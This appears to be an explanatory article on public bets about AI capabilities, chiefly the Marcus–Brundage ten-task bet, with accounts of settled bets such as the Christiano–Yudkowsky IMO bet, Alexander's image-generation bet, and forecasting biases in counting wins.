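The proof task is more exact, because the bettors revised it. They originally asked for the conversion of arbitrary proofs into formal language. A published proof usually relies on earlier results, and a computer can't check it until those results are also formalized, so a short paper could require years of background work. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Davis. Marcus and Brundage then limited the test to proofs that use only theorems and definitions from existing formal libraries, or that need a limited number of extra pages to connect to them. The page limit was to be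 announced later. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which will come from different areas of mathematics.

The revision makes each paper easier, but a system must convert all 20 correctly to pass. If its successes were independent, a system that could convert 90% of such papers would have only a 12% chance of passing. It would need to convert about 97% to have an even chance.

### Why seven successes are not enough

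Tasks 7, 8 and 9 are the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery. Brundage needs at least one of these three to win, even if AI passes all seven other tasks. He needs two if it fails one of the seven, and all three if it fails two. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made a similar point to Marcus and added that everyone would agree no AI had yet met that requirement. If the threshold were seven tasks instead of eight, Brundage could win without any of the three prize-worthy works.

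This makes 91% a very demanding figure. If Brundage were certain of the other seven tasks and the three hard ones were independent, he would need to give each of the three about a 55% chance to reach 91% overall. If he gave each of the seven a 95% chance instead, he would need about 73% for each of the three. Assuming independence is also generous to Brundage, since an AI that can't write a great novel probably can't write a great screenplay either.

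In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But Metaculus also gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. That is close to what the 2022 offer to Musk required, so Marcus was the favourite against Brundage but would probably have been the underdog if Musk had accepted.

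### The tasks in late 2026

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus (2025) had predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he wrote in a later review that none had solved more than four, "or maybe any". Taylor graded the prediction correct but thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

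Marcus supported his September count by noting that AI systems still make things up and don't write books worthy of a Pulitzer. The lack of such books bears directly on task 7. The made-up facts are less relevant than they seem, because the judges must consider what a team could build with $1 million and ten person-weeks. A system that checks each sentence of an obituary against its sources might pass task 3 even if the underlying model sometimes invents facts. Marcus's count of "approximately zero" is reasonable for tasks AI can do without error, but it's probably too low for tasks the judges would accept.

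**Films and novels.** The task on novels looks the closest to done. Films are harder to test fairly. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a transcript leaves out what the acting and camera work convey, and that a model can repeat explanations of a famous series from online discussions. The bet addresses the second problem by requiring a film the system hasn't seen or read about. Marcus said that if a film's plot is ambiguous, he would consider it a great answer to call the question hard and give considerations on each side.

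**Obituaries and legal briefs.** A program can look up every case that a brief cites and remove any that don't exist, so a tailored system should be able to meet the ban on invented cases. Lawyers would have to judge whether the real cases support the argument and whether the brief would persuade a court. Obituaries need wider checking because any date or anecdote could be false, but the bet's wording rules out only "obvious" hallucinations.

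**Video games.** In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with repeated attempts, and reported that AI struggles to learn from experience. Task 4 requires this kind of learning. But the benchmark didn't use a video game, and the result predates the stronger models of autumn 2026, so it can't settle how AI would do on the task now.

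**Long programs.** *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 review of ten forecasts about AI's abilities, considered whether AI could make a simple game from a one-paragraph request. The AI models Sol and Fable, which helped score the forecasts, rated this as probably possible, citing visual novels on the games store Steam that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. *Hurtling through 2026* cautioned that most of these games had probably taken more human work than writing one paragraph, but said that a good agent set-up could probably meet the forecast's strict criteria.

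The requirement that the code be "bug-free" is more likely to stop AI on this task than the length. Testing can reveal bugs but rarely proves there are none, and few human programmers could meet the standard over 10,000 lines. A commenter on the bet added that difficulty varies enormously with the kind of program, since a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site. AI has a strong chance if the judges ask for software that works as well as a good professional's, but it may fail on a single trivial error if they take the wording literally.

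**Formalized proofs** should be the easiest result to verify. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original theorem. AI's progress in mathematics makes success by the deadline plausible, but the main obstacle is the requirement to get 20 out of 20.

**Books and screenplays.** *Hurtling through 2026* also set a harder target for games. AI had to turn one paragraph into either ten hours of text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Sol and Fable agreed that AI had clearly not done this. An AI that can't write interactive fiction at that level is unlikely to write Pulitzer-caliber novels, though the target reflects one person's taste in games. One reader of the bet proposed a blind test, in which an AI passes if judges group its book with prize-winning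 human ones. The panel could adopt this test, but the terms don't require it.

### Does a great proof count as a scientific discovery?

Mathematics may give Brundage his best chance at one of the three hard tasks, because AI systems have now proved famous theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The bettors did not plan for this, and the only task on their list that is explicitly about mathematics is converting existing proofs.

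A panel could say no for several reasons. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and many people do not class it as a science. A proof can also answer a famous question without shifting any paradigm, especially if most experts already believed the answer and the method doesn't help with other problems. And if a researcher chose the problem, suggested the approach or repaired the argument, Marcus could say this was more than "little or no human involvement". The ten person-weeks in the judging rules don't clearly excuse such help, since they could cover building the system rather than making the discovery.

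However, "Nobel-caliber" describes how good the work must be, not which prize it could win. The bettors put task 9 among the achievements at the limit of the most proficient humans, and a proof that eluded generations of mathematicians belongs there. They also gave the judges broad discretion, and the bet is meant to test how capable and general AI has become. A strict reading still favours Marcus, mainly because of the words "paradigm-shifting" and "scientific". But if an AI found a proof on its own and its ideas changed how mathematicians work, a panel could reasonably give the task to Brundage.

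One reader suggested at the start that a specialised system like AlphaFold might pass task 9. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and its developers had just won a Nobel Prize. They designed it for that one problem, so it is close to the bespoke systems that the terms exclude and is a weaker candidate than an independent proof by a general model.

### Forecasts for the remaining year

As of December 2026, the bet is still open, with just over a year to run. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI should pass at least eight of the ten tasks. Brundage could also win with a weaker AI, so for anyone who accepts this forecast, it is roughly a minimum for his chances.

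Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the forecast. The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. Tadepalli argues that this estimate is evidence about automating AI research, and that AI could still lack the data to match experts in other fields. He finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks will hold AI back. Books and screenplays are clear examples, because no program can test whether a novel is any good. If he is right, AI could pass most of the list by the deadline, with Brundage's side of the bet depending on task 9.

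Forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025, almost two years ago. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. That is a reason to put Brundage's chances above the 17% he had then, but not anywhere near 91%.

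## Bets on AI capabilities that have been won or conceded

Brundage and Marcus's bet runs for another year, but several other bets on what AI can do are already over. In nearly all of those made since 2022, the person who expected faster progress won.

### An Olympiad gold medal, with no money at stake

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how soon AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that a system built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or higher, and Christiano later treated his estimate as exactly 16%.

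They staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano measured the stakes in bits of "epistemic credit". The forecaster who gave the actual outcome the higher probability earns the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If it did not, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, so Christiano would earn

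log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about one eighth.

Each man expected to come out slightly ahead by his own numbers, Christiano by 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky by 0.05. This kind of scoring reveals more than a money bet does, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating their honest probability.

One bit doubles the odds, so on a strict reading, someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano first wrote that, but a commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

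Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano is also weak evidence of how he compares with anyone else. One commenter gave 30%, which scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's forecast under the same rule. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. Christiano admitted he was uneasy that his own position was the contrarian one.

Christiano also wrote in advance how losing would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%, and conclude that he had been too sure he could foresee AI's future. A silver or bronze medal would change none of his views. He thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He expected to learn little from it about the nature of intelligence or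 about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He also thought it couldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

AI reached the silver standard in July 2024, which earned Yudkowsky nothing. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold. One commenter doubted that OpenAI's announcement yet met the bet's standards. Another thought it plainly showed the technical capability that Yudkowsky had predicted. A prediction market on the question later resolved yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

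### Five pictures and a premature victory

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Vitor thought that a real solution would need an internal model of the world and might be as hard as building human-level AI.

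On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best model available and generate ten images for each. The prompts asked for:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, whose raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

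Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Each side staked $100, according to the original terms quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The data-labelling company Surge AI wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but his own figure is better evidence.

Three months into the bet, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen did not generate pictures of people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI had ten of its raters check the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot in the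 basketball picture looked like a farmer. In a blind comparison, they preferred DALL-E 2 to Imagen on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had scored DALL-E 2 at zero. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1 | Surge AI |
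| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The rules set a strict standard for each picture but allowed ten attempts per prompt, so a model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has an even chance of passing that prompt. Google's Parti model, which Alexander also tried in 2022, passed two prompts and got a third right on the eleventh image. The extra attempts didn't affect the final result, because 4o produced all five winning pictures on the first attempt.

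Alexander ends his announcement by telling Vitor to pay, and quotes no reply from him. He also includes a harder prompt that 4o failed, for a single scene with a fox, a basketball, a raven and a newspaper headline. He takes the win as support for his view that "real understanding" is deeper pattern-matching. Ordinary progress was enough to fix these errors within three years, which Vitor had doubted, but results from five pictures aren't enough to establish what understanding is.

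### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet in response to a post that gave a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and proposed an even-odds bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. A commenter called Tomás B. accepted, with $500 on each side.

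Barnett later went through the list and found fault with almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion | Training compute was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
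| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
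| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

The "no more than one" rule made these errors matter more. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, an even bet would be fair when each had about a 23% chance, so the two men needed nearly every milestone to be unlikely.

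Barnett began to doubt the bet within months, after Google's rapid progress on MATH. He had relied on descriptions of the problems as difficult, but when he downloaded them, he found that ordinary mathematical software could solve many of them. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an already old model. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he had erred because he had expected AI progress to be too slow and had not noticed that he would lose if existing trends continued.

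Barnett conceded in March 2023, before he had strictly lost, Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid. They also conceded a second bet, in which they had staked $500 against $1,500 from Nathan Helm-Burger that at most one milestone would be reached by 2030. They needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett had said from the start that he would probably lose, but he took the bet because he thought the odds were good enough.

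Some readers had complained that neither bet contradicted the original post. A person who sees a 30% chance of danger has no obvious reason to accept a bet that needs a 50% or 75% chance of winning to be worthwhile. Barnett answered that his milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone expecting AGI soon should find them very likely. That was a good answer for the written tests but a weaker one for the robot milestone, because the post's author thought software could become dangerous before robots could wash dishes.

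Losing the bet changed Barnett's forecasts. Over about two years, he moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should have moved further, arguing that the lost bet supported dates of 2025–2029. Barnett replied that regulation, war or other setbacks could still hold back the effects of very impressive software.

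### Besiroglu changes sides

In March 2025 Besiroglu bet on faster progress, against the mathematician Daniel Litt. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if by March 2030 AI can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and at a computing cost of at most $100,000 per paper. Litt gave him odds of 3 to 1, so Litt needed at least a 75% chance of being right to break even on average.

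Litt was also the judge, and he ruled against himself despite having money at stake, which makes his concession unusually credible. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his February statement that he now expected to lose, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August that he had conceded, more than three years early.

Litt had also been cautious in July 2025, after the IMO results. In remarks that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted, he said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) covered the proof sixteen months later.

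### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his subsequent bet with Barnett, who this time took the optimistic side. By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterms and grade it as he would a student. If it gets an A or A− on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok or another agreed economist if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair.

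OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. Only three of his students had done better. Barnett ran the exam separately and scored GPT-4's answers at 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. GPT-4 answered one true-or-false question differently in the two runs, earning four points from Caplan and ten from Barnett. The bet allows only one attempt at each exam, so this kind of variation could affect the result.

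Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his answers in its training data, so he gave it an exam from a new course. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029, and he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed me".

But Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would fall short of five As about 11% of the time, which is consistent with his estimate. If each man stands to gain or lose $500, waiting is worth $100–150 more to Caplan than conceding. He also holds Barnett's money in the meantime, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay.

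There is no public sign that Caplan has since conceded or paid, so the bet remains open, though he has admitted that his forecast was wrong. In early 2025, users of the prediction site Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning.

### A bet on an AI crash

In 2025 a writer called Remmelt bet Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, so the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is one in six. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of these events: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million in either year, and the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion.

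Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. By early 2026 both AI companies had earned more than the thresholds for both years. At most one of the three conditions could still be met, and Abramovitch asked for payment. The bet is decided, although its formal deadline is the end of December.

Remmelt had thought the most likely crash was a collapse in investment while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. All three criteria measure revenue, so he could have been right about the crash and still lost. The result is also weak evidence for rapid progress, because Abramovitch expected only gradual improvement.

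### Do the optimists always win?

Counting only settled bets exaggerates how often optimists win. In a bet that AI will do something by a given date, the optimist can win as soon as it happens, but the sceptic must wait for the deadline. Suppose people make 100 such bets with ten-year deadlines, and optimists win 40 of them, spread evenly over the decade. After four years, optimists will have won 16 bets and sceptics none. The other 84 will still be open, including the 60 that sceptics will win.

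The programmer Jeff Atwood has bet fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000, for charity, that fully autonomous cars, able to drive in all conditions, won't be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030 (Coding Horror, *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*). Carmack could win at any time before then, but Atwood can't win until that date unless Carmack concedes.

This bias helps explain why Litt's concession is already on the list. It doesn't explain Alexander's win, because his bet had a fixed test date and ran its full three years. Yudkowsky won his bet at the last of the four contests that counted toward it. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early, but their 2026 deadline has since passed, and the IMO gold alone met one of the two milestones needed to beat them.

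People also choose which bets to make. An open offer such as Barnett and Besiroglu's attracts people who notice that its terms are too generous. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for other disagreements, including some where Yudkowsky would have made the bold prediction, but found no clear-cut ones that would be settled in time. Optimists can also avoid losing by not accepting a bet. Musk, for example, never answered Marcus's offer to bet against AI surpassing any human by the end of 2025.

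AI optimists have lost bets when sceptics held them to a deadline. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game in 1968. McCarthy said that a computer would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not. Donald Michie, another AI researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. Others had joined the bet by then, and one of them, Ed Kozdrowicki, never paid, according to a newsletter piece by Levy quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki. Programs began to defeat some of the top human players only in the late 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, so McCarthy was right that computers would come to beat strong players but expected it too soon.

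The computer scientist John Tromp won a similar bet on the board game Go. In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go enthusiasts when programs would reach a strong amateur level. In his reply, reproduced on computer-go.info, Tromp wondered whether the others would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that Cook waited until 2010 to hold the match, which Tromp won by four games to none.

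Both cases predate modern AI. More recently, Gizmodo's *Tesla Stans Can't Believe They're About to Lose a Boatload of Money* described people who had bet that Tesla would launch its robotaxis and were about to lose because the rules excluded invitation-only programmes. Tesla had started a service in Austin, but only for invited passengers and with a human safety monitor in the front seat. One user argued that people who paid $4.20 for a ride were customers, not testers.

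Forecasting surveys are a useful check because they score everyone on the same date, so early wins can't distort the results. Their results are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected more AI progress in 2025 than occurred, although Epoch AI didn't think they should change their views much as a group. Todd's comparison over 18 months found that experts and superforecasters had expected too little progress.
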